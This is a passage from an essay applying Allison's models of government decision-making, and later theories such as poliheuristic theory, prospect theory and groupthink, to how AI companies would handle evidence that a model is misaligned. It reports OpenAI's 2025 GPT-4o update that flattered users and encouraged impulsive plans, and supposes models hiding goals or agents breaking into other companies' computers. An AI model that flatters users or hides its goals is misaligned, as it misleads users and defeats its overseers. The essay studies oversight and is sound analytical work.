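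But nobody at the meeting mentioned that the United States also had nuclear-armed fighter-bombers in Turkey. Sagan found that these planes went on alert on October 22, ready to take off within 15 minutes, and Kennedy's special instruction did not cover them. Their bombs had no coded locks. The squadron's commander later remembered exhausted crews and said there were "some guys you wouldn't trust with a .22 rifle."

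Sagan also found that a decision to be cautious had only a limited effect. General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, agreed with the British prime minister not to raise the alliance's alert level, because mobilization could help start a war. The US Air Force commander in Europe nevertheless did what he could to get his planes ready for nuclear combat, as his superiors in Washington wanted.

These cases are stronger evidence than the delayed U-2 flight because the President could not choose or bargain over something he didn't know about. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) similarly notes that the tapes record one part of the crisis, and that Kennedy was often "only dimly aware" of events elsewhere.

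Sagan's figures conflict with Allison's main prediction, that an organization will do tomorrow what it is doing today. During the Cuban missile crisis, the number of nuclear weapons on active alert at Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, rose from 1,433 to 2,952. Its B-52s flew 2,088 missions without a crash. The Air Force's alert plans would have been a much better guide to its behavior than what it was doing before the crisis.

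### Simple rules and unpredictable behavior

Bendor and Hammond considered Model II one of the strongest parts of Allison's book, but they thought he was wrong to assume that an organization with simple procedures would behave simply and predictably. The nuclear alert shows one reason this assumption can fail. A rule such as "if the President raises the alert level, load the bombers" never changes, but the behavior it produces depends on events.

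Even a rule that depends only on the past can be hard to predict. Suppose an agency's figure for this year is x, somewhere between 0 and 1, and next year's figure is always 3.7 × x × (1 − x). Starting from 0.4, the next few values are about 0.89, 0.37, 0.86 and 0.44. After ten years the figure is 0.53, but starting from 0.41 would have given 0.83. Bendor and Hammond use this formula to show that a fixed rule needn't give steady results. They don't claim that real agencies follow it.

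Their example about learning is closer to office life. An official has two procedures, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. After each success the official becomes a little more likely to use the same procedure again, and after each failure a little less likely. If p and q are the two success rates, and successes and failures shift the official's habits equally strongly, the better procedure gets used in the long run a fraction

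(1 − q) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

of the time. Here that is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the official never stops switching. A perfectly rational official who knew the success rates would use the better procedure every time, so in this case the actor in Model I is more predictable than the one in Model II.

Large organizations also have many rules, and some conflict. An analyst may know every rule and still not know which one people will apply. Bendor and Hammond compare this to a judge choosing among precedents.

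They also reject the idea that an organization must be as limited as its members. A person can attend to only one thing at a time, while an organization can put a different specialist on each part of a problem. It can also have several teams work separately on the same part, as the US Navy did with a key component of the Polaris missile. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five teams that each have a 30% chance, the chance is 83%.

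Allison's view of routines was pessimistic partly because he compared organizations with a perfectly rational person. Simon had compared them with a real person working alone, and by that standard they look impressive. The 1999 edition comes somewhat closer to Simon's view. It describes how photo interpreters examined about 28,000 feet of film from six U-2 flights in roughly a day, which no President could have done alone.

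A narrower version of Model II is still useful, because an analyst who knows an organization's plans can often predict which options it will offer and how it will carry out an order. Predicting which plan it will use takes more information, and assuming it will act as it did yesterday is only a reasonable first guess.

### An AI company's routines

AI companies have routines of the same kind. Researchers run a standard set of tests before a release, and the results go to a launch review. Engineers take turns on call for outages and security alerts. The safety framework is also a routine. If a model fails a test of whether it helps build biological weapons, someone is responsible for the problem and has a prepared response. But if a researcher only has a feeling that a model has become evasive, there may be no form or meeting for reporting it.

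Model II predicts that such evidence will go to whichever team handles the most similar familiar problem, perhaps as a complaint about quality. Meanwhile, the training run or launch will continue because it is already scheduled. If the company acts, it will probably do something it has done before, such as restoring an older version. Afterward, it will add a test for that failure.

A published safety framework may not change this. In March 1941 senior air officers in Hawaii wrote an excellent plan for defending the island, and officials in Washington admired it. Nine months later the plan was still in effect, but the patrol aircraft it required had not arrived. An outsider judging a safety framework should therefore ask whether the company has the staff to carry it out and whether those staff have ever practiced a pause.

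OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that the company released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had not intended this, so it counts as misalignment in the broad sense, though nothing suggests that the model was pursuing a hidden goal.

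Before the launch, results from the standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company considered the testers' concerns and launched anyway.

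By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

This is close to what Model II predicts. Bendor and Hammond would also see value in having several testers, since some testers noticed a problem the automated tests missed. But extra testers help only if somebody acts on what they find.

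Model I can also explain the launch, since a single rational decision-maker might well have trusted good numbers over a vague feeling. One detail in OpenAI's account somewhat favors Model II. Hands-on testing had always carried weight in the company's high-level safety checks, so a similar hunch might have stopped the launch if it had concerned cyberattacks instead of personality. This isn't decisive, because a rational company would also be more cautious about cyberattacks. The account also doesn't identify who supported or opposed the launch, so it can't rule out internal bargaining.

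Restoring the old model also worked unusually well here because it stopped the flattery. Restoring an old model would do much less about an AI agent that had already broken into another company's computers, so OpenAI's response to its own agents in 2026 is a harder test of Model II.

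## Bargaining among people with different aims

In Model III, several people share power over a decision and disagree about what to do, and their bargaining produces the decision. A Model III analyst of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would first ask who argued for the launch and who argued against it.

### How the bargaining works

Allison calls the participants "players" and describes them as people in jobs. In Washington the main players are the President and the heads of the large departments and agencies. Others include their personal staffs, the lower officials who write most of the proposals, and sometimes members of Congress or journalists. At an AI company the players might include the chief executive, the heads of research, product and security, the researchers who found the evidence, and a large investor.

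Players' jobs affect what they think the problem is. A secretary of state spends the day reading embassy reports and has to keep diplomats' loyalty, so he or she tends to see a foreign crisis as a matter for diplomacy. Allison sums this up with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit." He adds that people also bring "baggage" to a job, such as old convictions, programs they have promised to support and debts to friends. Most players fight hard because they think the choice matters and their colleagues are about to get it wrong, so Allison doesn't assume they are cynical.

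A player's influence depends on advantages like formal authority, expertise and the backing of a big organization, on the player's skill in using them, and on what everyone else believes about that skill. Losing one argument makes the next one harder to win, so sensible players avoid arguments they expect to lose. A head of safety with weak evidence about one model might keep quiet in order to have more influence when a worse model comes up.

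Allison thought that in a hurried meeting, confident people overpower those who are unsure. A player who favors a pause by only 51 to 49 therefore has a reason to argue as if the case for it were overwhelming.

Each kind of issue has an action channel, a regular route to a decision that determines which players take part, when they join and who carries out the result. Suppose a researcher reports that a model seems to be hiding something. If the report goes to a launch review, product managers will take part and the group will discuss delaying the launch. If it goes to the security team as an incident, the team will discuss containing the model, and the product managers may not hear of it until the next day. The security team is probably more likely to restrict the model, even though the evidence is the same.

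Even the order of discussion can matter. Imagine three executives with these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head of safety** | Pause | Restrict | Carry on |
| **Chief executive** | Restrict | Carry on | Pause |
| **Head of product** | Carry on | Pause | Restrict |

The head of product would rather stop selling the model for a month than sell a crippled version. By two votes to one, this group prefers pausing to restricting, restricting to carrying on, and carrying on to pausing. If they first choose between a pause and restrictions, the pause wins and then loses to carrying on. If they first choose between carrying on and restrictions, restrictions win and then lose to a pause. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. This can't happen in Model I, because a single rational actor can't have preferences that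 run in a circle.

Allison took the word "resultant" from physics, where two tugs pulling a ship in different directions move it along a line that neither is pulling. Suppose the head of safety wants a pause, the head of product wants to carry on and the company's lawyer wants to tell the government. After two days they agree to keep serving existing customers, take no new ones and run more tests. Nobody proposed this at the start, and an outsider who tries to infer the company's aim from it will probably be wrong. Sometimes, instead of a compromise, one side wins or somebody makes a mistake. Allison thought a government's actions are usually a collage of all these things.

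Models II and III are hard to separate because an action channel is itself a kind of routine. Allison applied both to the delayed U-2 flight, which he treated under Model II as a product of intelligence procedures. Under Model III, he treated the October 4 decision to send the plane as a victory for CIA director John McCone, who had been lobbying for it. In 1972, Allison and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, merged the two models. The new version centered on bargaining, with routines limiting what the players knew and could order.

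Bendor and Hammond complained that Allison never cleanly separated the two. A rough test is to imagine somebody else in the job. If the result would be the same, routine probably explains it; if not, the person mattered. Bendor and Hammond also found it unclear whether Allison's players are supposed to be rational. Model III doesn't seem to need irrational players, since each of the three executives above is consistent.

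### How Kennedy's advisers arrived at a blockade

Allison's Model III account of the blockade begins before anyone had photographed the missiles, when Republicans were making Cuba a main issue in the November 1962 congressional elections. Kennedy responded by declaring that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba and promising to act if any appeared. Khrushchev had also privately assured him that he would do nothing to make Kennedy's political problem worse. According to Allison, Kennedy's first reaction to the photographs was, "He can't do that to me!" Because he had publicly promised to act, doing nothing was no longer a reasonable choice for him, even if it might have been one for the United States.

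President Kennedy's advisers saw different problems in the same photographs of missiles in Cuba. McNamara thought the missiles barely changed the strategic balance, since it mattered little whether a missile came from Cuba or the Soviet Union, and at first saw no reason to start a crisis over them. The Joint Chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Castro, which the CIA had failed to do at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. McCone had been warning about missiles for weeks and wanted an air strike. Robert Kennedy worried that a surprise attack would put his brother in the position of Tojo, Japan's prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor.

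On Tuesday, October 16, the President and most of the group favored a quick strike on the missiles alone, but by Thursday evening he had tentatively chosen a blockade. McNamara had realized by then that Kennedy would insist on something forceful, and had settled on the blockade as a fallback. On Wednesday the President flew to Connecticut for a campaign event, so that the Soviets wouldn't guess what he knew, and left his brother Robert informally in charge. While he was away, Robert and the President's adviser Theodore Sorensen joined McNamara in supporting the blockade. Robert and Sorensen met the President's plane that evening, and Sorensen handed him a four-page memo. Its strongest argument was that an air strike couldn't be kept small. This argument rested on the Air Force estimate that nobody examined properly until the following week.

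President Kennedy also trusted the supporters of an air strike, who included the Chiefs, McCone and former secretary of state Dean Acheson, less than he trusted the three men who wanted a blockade. Allison thought the air strike might have gone ahead if any one of these factors had been missing. Robert Kennedy said later that if any of six of the fourteen people involved had been President, the world might have blown up.

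The blockade of Cuba looks like a resultant, Allison's term for an outcome produced by bargaining, since hardly anyone wanted it at first. But his 1969 account relied heavily on the recollections of people who admired the Kennedys, and the tapes of the meetings don't entirely support those recollections. On the first day, for example, Robert Kennedy also wondered aloud about a pretext for invading Cuba.

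### Can the leader overrule everyone?

In the group of fourteen that debated the Soviet missiles, President Kennedy had appointed most of the others and could ignore all of them. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, built much of his criticism of Allison on this. A President chooses the heads of departments, usually picks people who share his values, influences their budgets and standing, and can dismiss them when they stop being useful. He also designs the action channels, and Krasner says the most important of these is "the President's ear." Robert Kennedy took part because his brother wanted him there, since being attorney general gave him no particular claim to help decide about Soviet missiles.

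Kennedy also overruled his advisers. After a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba on October 27, the ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site in response, but Kennedy vetoed the strike. Krasner argues that Kennedy alone also made the most important choice of the crisis, which was to reject both inaction and quiet diplomacy. Allison lists so many political pressures on Kennedy that the choice looks inevitable, but Krasner thinks another President might have accepted the political damage.

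In the example of the three executives, the chief executive has one vote, like everyone else. Krasner would reject that assumption. If the chief executive can impose restrictions without winning a vote, the circle of preferences doesn't matter.

Robert Art made a similar case in 1973. In passages quoted in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes, 1994), he expects officials to get their way on "institutional bread and butter issues" that neither the President nor the important members of Congress care about. On other issues, much depends on how determined the President is. This leaves plenty of room for bargaining over budgets, but much less in a crisis.

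Krasner also had a moral objection. If the Vietnam War resulted from bureaucratic processes and no President really chose it, voters have nobody to punish. He thought leaders would find this theory very convenient. It would be just as convenient for a chief executive who had kept a dangerous model running, because they could blame the launch process.

Krasner's argument has weaknesses. He says that bureaucracies set policy only where the President isn't paying attention, and that the President's values determine what gets attention, so almost anything a bureaucracy does can count as evidence of those values. He also makes two large concessions. He accepts that a President who is short of time may have to choose from the options on offer, and he found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them. One example that persuaded him on the second point,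 the Navy's supposed refusal to move the blockade line, turned out to be false. But the nuclear-armed planes in Turkey, which Kennedy's special order didn't cover, also support that point.

Krasner's view is also some distance from Model I, since he thinks that a new leader with different values could change everything.

### A founder compared with a President

In some ways the founder of an AI company fits Krasner's description better than a President does. A founder can hire and fire executives without asking the Senate, reorganize the company quickly, and decide who hears about a problem. The company has no permanent civil service. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, so he doesn't have to worry about the board.

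Most founders don't have Zuckerberg's voting control, so a board can dismiss them at any time, while removing a President before an election is extremely hard. Founders have more control than a President over who takes part in decisions, but less over whether those people stay. An official who resigns from the State Department can't take the department's work to a rival government, but an AI researcher can do something close to that by joining a rival company, which will pay well for it. Founders also depend on outside investors for money and computing power.

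In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman, answered to the six-member board of a nonprofit. Its members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three directors who didn't work there, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On November 17, the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he was back less than a week later. The dispute was about Altman's honesty rather than an AI crisis, but it shows that the board's formal authority over a leading AI company was not enough to make its decision last.

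Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records Sutskever's October 2025 testimony that he wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the independent directors, but not to Altman or Brockman, because he was having the discussions only with the independent directors.

Sutskever and the three independent directors built an action channel by lining up their votes without a discussion in front of the whole board. Firing Altman took four votes out of six, and they had exactly four. If one of them had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie. A full-board discussion would have given Altman and Brockman time to win over one of the four.

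In their trial coverage, Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that Toner testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behavior, not any single event. Toner also testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. The board had the legal power to replace the chief executive but relied on him for much of what it knew about the company.

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had similar complaints. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disputes the general picture. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and reports that he attributed the trouble to misunderstandings. The trial didn't settle this dispute. Musk had accused Altman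 and Brockman of turning OpenAI into a moneymaking business behind his back, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims.

After the firing, the board made Murati interim chief executive. Altman still had contacts at the company. CBS News describes a text exchange in which he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic. According to Drew, Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea. Drew notes that a merger might have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies.

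The staff ended the dispute over Altman's firing when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised them jobs. Neither the staff as a group nor Microsoft had a vote on the board, but together they could make its decision worthless. Some employees were probably loyal to Altman, some wanted to protect a planned sale of their shares, and the board had given all of them very little explanation. It is hard to say which mattered most.

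Sutskever signed the letter too, three days after voting to fire Altman. He held the same job and board seat throughout, but his view of the consequences had changed. A theory in which people's opinions follow from their jobs would not have predicted that change.

The settlement was a good example of a resultant. Altman returned as chief executive but not, at first, as a director, and he accepted an independent investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board, two outsiders joined it, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The Mendocino Voice (2026) says that McCauley resigned, while CBS News says that Toner and McCauley were ousted. Both descriptions seem fair, because McCauley had the formal right to stay, but the company might not have survived if the old board had insisted on its rights.

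Krasner could claim some of this as support, since Altman, the founder, won and his critics on the board left. But he won because hundreds of employees threatened to quit rather than work for anyone else, and he had to give something up. If he had tried to keep a model running that most of his researchers believed was dangerous, the same threat might have worked against him. A board that wants to stop a model therefore needs the staff to believe it, but in 2023 the staff hadn't seen the directors' 52-page memo.

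### Does the job determine the opinion?

Model III would be most useful if an analyst could use people's job titles to predict what they will argue for, because anyone can find out who runs the product team, but information about private opinions is scarce.

Krasner thought the Cuban missile crisis itself was evidence against the claim that officials' positions follow from their jobs. The Joint Chiefs wanted to use force, as the theory predicts, but McNamara ran the Defense Department and was among the most cautious participants. Acheson had no department to defend. In 1966 and 1967, during the Vietnam War, the secretary of defense called for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military. Allison can explain these cases by the "baggage" officials bring to their jobs, but the more an explanation relies on baggage, the less an analyst can predict from the job.

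Rhodes tested the idea on US Navy spending, where it ought to do well. Aviators, submariners and sailors on surface ships form three rival communities, which naval officers call unions. The chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer, comes from one of them and strongly influences what the Navy buys. Admirals and scholars had attributed the Navy's purchases to this rivalry. If they were right, aircraft should get more money when an aviator is in charge.

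Rhodes used the Navy's procurement budgets for fiscal years 1956 to 1988 to estimate how the share spent on aircraft varied with the chief's background, allowing for wars and long-term trends. The chief's background made no statistically significant difference, and the only significant result was a gradual decline in the aircraft share over the whole period. He ran similar tests on new ships from 1953 to 1988 and on the makeup of the fleet from 1950 to 1986, and the chief's background explained little there either. Chiefs who were submariners seemed to buy fewer surface warships, but they didn't buy more submarines.

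One of the chiefs, Elmo Zumwalt, was a surface officer who wrote that he had corrected his predecessors' bias toward aviation. Aircraft got 34.5% of the procurement budget under Zumwalt and 35.5% under the three chiefs before him, a difference small enough to be chance. The share was lower, at 31.6%, under his immediate predecessor. Zumwalt apparently believed he had won a bureaucratic dispute that had no visible effect on the budget, so memoirs may be a poor guide to whether bargaining mattered.

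Rhodes chose a case where Model III was most likely to work, whereas Allison chose one where he thought it was least likely to, so the model's failure in Rhodes's case is serious. Rhodes concluded that shared ideas about naval warfare explain the fleet better than rival interests do. But thirty-three budgets and a handful of chiefs could easily be too few to reveal a modest effect. The three unions might also have reached a lasting truce over their shares, which would be a kind of bargain, but one that no longer depended on who was chief.

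*Informing the Leader* (Schub, 2022) reports a much larger test, in a setting closer to a crisis. Schub collected records of what advisers told American Presidents from Eisenhower to Carter in 61 Cold War cases in which the United States considered using force. The records contain 5,404 memos and spoken remarks by 176 people. For each case, Schub judged whether civilian officials from the Defense Department or the State Department took the more aggressive position.

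Defense was more aggressive than State in 30% of cases, State was more aggressive in 25%, and there was no real difference in nearly half. The gap between the departments could be due to chance, and individuals changed sides. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of it. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial targets around Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers agreed to it.

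The advisers' departments did affect what they talked about. Schub trained software on 475 passages he had sorted by hand, then used it to judge whether each department's advice in a crisis was mainly about the enemy's military or its politics. State Department advice was about 60% more likely than other advice to be mainly political. After North Korea shot down an American spy plane in 1969, for example, defense officials compared air strikes with mining harbors, while diplomats discussed how the Soviet Union would react. State Department officials also sounded less certain. Words such as "possibility" and "approximately" made up 5.6% of what they said, against 5.0% for everyone else. Schub attributes most of this difference to the subject, because it is easier to count an enemy's missiles than to judge its resolve. He concludes that what advisers know depends on which department they work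 in.

Schub's comparison of policy positions left out uniformed officers, whose positions were the easiest to predict in the Cuban missile crisis. He also looked only at advice that reached the President, and he accepts that lower-level officials may be more parochial. Still, 61 crises are better evidence than one, and they count heavily against the idea that job titles predict what senior advisers recommend.

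Schub's result is more worrying if Allison is right that the more certain person tends to win. People who study whether a model has hidden goals are in a similar position to the diplomats, because they have to judge intentions from patchy evidence, and honest experts on that question will hedge. The head of product can give exact figures for users and revenue, so the experts' warning could lose even if nobody in the meeting has selfish aims. Something like this may have happened before the GPT-4o launch, when good test scores outweighed a few testers' unease.

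### Staff and bosses on the same letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a petition for the U.S. government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. A copy of the signatory list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous. The total was 1,324 within a few days, according to Willison (2026).

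Rank clearly didn't determine people's views on this question, although a simple version of Model III would predict that researchers would sign and their bosses, who have to answer to investors, would not. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and was running Safe Superintelligence. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

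Of the first 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. Working at Anthropic may make people more worried about AI, but worried people also choose to work there, and Anthropic may prefer to hire them, so their opinions may have come before their jobs. Krasner made the same point about Presidents and their appointees.

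The letter is weaker evidence about what these people would do in a crisis. Axios reports that the signatories accept that no lab can slow down alone. A chief executive can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to pause next week, as Model I's formula for a rational lab predicts. The head of safety and the head of product could both sign the letter and then disagree about the first suspect model. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing even though their bosses had signed.

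### What is left of Model III

Job titles are a poor guide to what senior people will recommend in a crisis, so an analyst should not use them to make that prediction. They may still be useful for predicting what junior people will recommend. Art expected junior officials to defend the long-term interests of their institutions, and a product manager whose bonus depends on a launch date might behave similarly.

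Action channels hold up better against the objections. Krasner is right that leaders often design them, but that makes the design more important, because a leader who hears mostly from the product team will learn mostly what that team knows. Schub doesn't show how leaders combine the advice they get, which researchers have studied directly in experiments on group decisions. Still, his findings suggest that an outsider can learn more from the list of people in a meeting than from guessing how each of them will vote.

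Bargaining seems to depend on whether the leader can overrule or replace the other players in time. Kennedy could overrule the ExCom in an afternoon, so his values explain a lot of what happened. OpenAI's directors couldn't replace 700 employees over a weekend, so they had to make a deal. A government decision, such as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, may involve more people the leader can't remove, since a President can't fire senators or judges.

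An AI company's decision about a suspect model is likely to follow the chief executive's own views if the chief executive is paying attention and could do without anyone who objects. If the objectors include the only engineers who understand the model, or the company that supplies the computers, the result is more likely to be a compromise that nobody proposed at the start. Both predictions could be written down in advance.

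## Later theories of how leaders and groups decide

When a chief executive can overrule everyone else, the outcome depends on how that person thinks. Model I assumes that the leader weighs every option fairly. Psychologists and political scientists have since proposed theories of how leaders fall short of this, and of what goes wrong when they decide with a group of advisers.

### Ruling options out before weighing them

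Poliheuristic theory, which the political scientist Alex Mintz developed in the 1990s, splits a decision into two stages. The leader first rejects every option that does badly on one vital criterion, then compares the rest more carefully. For a politician, that criterion is usually political survival. Mintz calls the first stage "noncompensatory" because benefits elsewhere can't make up for failing on that criterion.

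Mintz (2005), in *Applied Decision Analysis*, explains how to turn this into a prediction. The analyst lists the leader's options and the relevant considerations, rates each option on each consideration from −10 to +10, and can give some more weight than others. The table below does this for a chief executive whose newest model may be misaligned. The ratings are invented, and safety counts double in the total.

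| | Company survival | Safety | Position against rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 5 | −9 | 5 | −8 |
| **Watch closely** | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Roll back** | −2 | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| **Pause** | −7 | 9 | −6 | 5 |

If the chief executive added up all the ratings, the pause would have the highest total. A poliheuristic chief executive starts with the first column, survival. Suppose this person rejects any option rated below −5 there, because investors might leave and the company might go bankrupt. This rules out the pause before the chief executive considers its safety rating of 9. Rolling back has the highest total of the three remaining options, so the company restores an older model.

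Stronger evidence of danger may not change this. Even if the safety rating of the pause rises to 10, the pause is still ruled out, whereas under the rational formula a large enough risk always leads to a pause. But if a big investor promised to fund the company through a pause, and this raised the survival rating from −7 to −4, the pause would pass the first stage and be chosen with a total of 8. The theory therefore predicts that a financial guarantee can sometimes lead to a pause when a frightening test result can't, unless the result is so frightening that carrying on would also threaten the company. The order also matters, because a chief executive who started with safety and used the same cut-off would drop "continue" and choose the pause.

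Kennedy's choice in 1962 fits the theory fairly well, since his public promise to act had ruled out doing nothing before anyone compared the military merits of inaction with those of a blockade.

A rational actor who gave enormous weight to avoiding bankruptcy would often make the same choice as a poliheuristic one, so the choice alone doesn't show which theory is right. The theories differ in how the leader reaches it. According to Mintz, poliheuristic theory is wrong about a decision if the leader let an option's strengths make up for its weaknesses, studied each option as a whole, or would have chosen the same thing whatever the order. Minutes of a meeting could show this. If executives spent an hour on how much danger a pause would remove and then narrowly decided against it, the theory would be wrong about that decision.

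A bigger problem is deciding which criterion is vital. *Key Concepts in the Poliheuristic Theory of Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2023) reviews a study of three Turkish decisions about Cyprus, all of which the study counted as support for the theory. In 1967 Prime Minister Demirel had political reasons for rejecting inaction, as the theory predicts. But in 1964 his predecessor İnönü ruled out a full invasion because of the trouble it would cause abroad, and in 1974 Prime Minister Ecevit ruled out both inaction and air strikes on diplomatic grounds. These cases don't contradict Mintz (2004), who says in *How Do Leaders Make Decisions* only that the vital criterion is typically political. But if analysts can choose the criterion after the fact, they can make the theory fit almost any decision.

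For an AI company, the analyst would have to choose between the company's survival and the chief executive's own job, which can favor opposite choices. After the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023, a chief executive who expected a similar revolt over a dangerous model might rule out continuing with it and never reconsider.

Christensen and Redd (2004), in *Bureaucrats Versus the Ballot Box in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, ran an experiment on whether it matters who advises a leader about the political consequences of each option. Either advisers who represented organizations included this advice in their recommendations, or a separate political adviser gave it. Participants treated a bad political evaluation as a reason to reject an option outright, even when it came from the organizations' advisers. Having several such advisers could also change the political evaluations, and with them the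 final choice.

This suggests that poliheuristic theory and Model III are more compatible than they look. A head of product who wants to prevent a pause may only need to convince the chief executive that the company wouldn't survive one, not that the AI model is safe. Several executives who agree about this may be more convincing than one.

*Key Concepts* also describes an earlier experiment by Redd, which found that a political adviser's presence made participants more likely to screen options in this way. If that carries over to companies, a safety team has some reason to first meet the chief executive without the finance department.

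### Feeling ahead and feeling behind

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. *Political Leadership and Decision Analysis* (Brulé, Mintz and DeRouen, 2013) summarizes the theory as saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. People take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

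Imagine two labs facing the same choice. If either one pauses, it will end the year with 50 million users. If it carries on, it has a 40% chance of ending the year with 100 million and a 60% chance that its model causes a scandal that drives everyone away. Carrying on leads to 40 million users on average, so a lab that wanted only the highest average would pause.

Now suppose a gain of x million users feels worth √x, and a loss of x million feels like −2√x. These formulas simplify the ones psychologists use, but they have the right shape. A loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, and the second 50 million users gained or lost matter less than the first.

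The first lab compares itself with last year, when it had no users, so it feels ahead. Pausing is worth √50, or about 7.1, and carrying on is worth 0.4 × √100, or 4, so the lab pauses.

The second lab compares itself with a rival that has 100 million users, so it sees pausing as a certain loss of 50 million, which feels like −2√50, or about −14.1. Carrying on brings a 40% chance of no loss and a 60% chance of losing 100 million, which feels like 0.6 × (−2√100), or −12. Because carrying on feels less painful, the second lab keeps the suspect model running, even though it has the same evidence and odds as the first.

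If labs that are behind take more risks, that alone is poor evidence for prospect theory, because a perfectly rational team that learns it is weak also cuts safety in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. A better test would vary what executives compare while keeping the lab's real position fixed. This is possible because many companies lead on one measure and trail on another. Prospect theory predicts that executives will take more risk after seeing a chart of a rival's better test scores than after seeing a chart of their own higher revenue, while a rational lab would make the same decision after either chart.

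The theory doesn't determine which reference point people will use, a weakness it shares with poliheuristic theory's vital count. A plausible guess for crises is that executives already think of the coming launch, and the money from it, as theirs by the time evidence of misalignment turns up. Any delay would then feel like a loss, even to executives at the leading lab. Brulé and colleagues cite research linking crisis decisions to taking risks to avoid or reverse losses.

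### Too much agreement, or too little

The psychologist Irving Janis began studying bad group decisions in the 1970s. He described groupthink, in which members of a group value agreement so much that they ignore contrary information and keep their doubts to themselves. Nautilus' *What Makes Group Decisions Go Wrong. And Right* lists the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War among his examples.

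Brulé and colleagues argue that groupthink is most likely when a group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who doesn't tolerate dissent, and has no set procedure for making decisions. A crisis, a recent failure or a choice with moral overtones makes groupthink even more likely, because members then look to one another for reassurance. An AI company with a secret model could easily meet several of these conditions. Its staff can't discuss the evidence with outsiders, and many joined because they believe in the company's mission.

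Groupthink can favor stopping as well as carrying on. For example, a close-knit group of safety researchers could talk one another into a pause on thin evidence. The theory predicts that the company will stick to whatever most of the group believed at the start, without consulting outside experts or preparing a backup plan.

Janis worried about groups with too little disagreement. Mintz and Wayne (2016), in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, describe the opposite, polythink, in which members see different problems, want different solutions and struggle to agree. Sometimes they choose a compromise that no one strongly objects to. Obama, for example, had promised to withdraw from Iraq in 16 months, some commanders wanted 23, and his administration chose 19. At other times the group can't compromise, and the old policy continues. Mintz and Wayne think this is why the administration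 kept containing Iran in 2009, after Obama had campaigned on talking to it.

An AI company's existing policy is usually to keep the model running, so polythink makes that outcome more likely even if most executives would prefer something else.

These signs help to tell the two conditions apart:

| | Groupthink | Polythink |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreement** | Members keep their doubts private | Members quarrel, sometimes personally |
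| **Leaks** | Less likely | More likely, to undermine a rival's position |
| **Arguments** | Nearly everyone describes the choice the same way | Members describe it in opposite ways |
| **Usual result** | The majority's early view, with no fallback | A weak compromise, or no change |

Groupthink and polythink share two other signs, which therefore don't help tell them apart. The group considers too few options, and it won't reopen one that it has rejected. Members refuse to look again under groupthink because they are too sure of themselves, and under polythink because they don't want to repeat an argument.

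Mintz and Wayne also suggest measuring polythink directly, by comparing the options and considerations each member has in mind. Nearly identical lists point to groupthink, and lists with little in common to polythink. A company could collect these lists in ten minutes before a meeting. This might work better than watching for leaks, since Mintz and Wayne accept that a badly divided group may not leak if it works in secret. Because some disagreement is normal, they diagnose polythink only when most of the symptoms are present.

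The diagnosis matters because the two conditions need opposite remedies. If a suspect model has been running for a week because nobody wanted to disagree, the group needs a dissenter. But when the delay comes from six executives who each want a different plan, another dissenter would make the problem worse, and someone has to end the argument.

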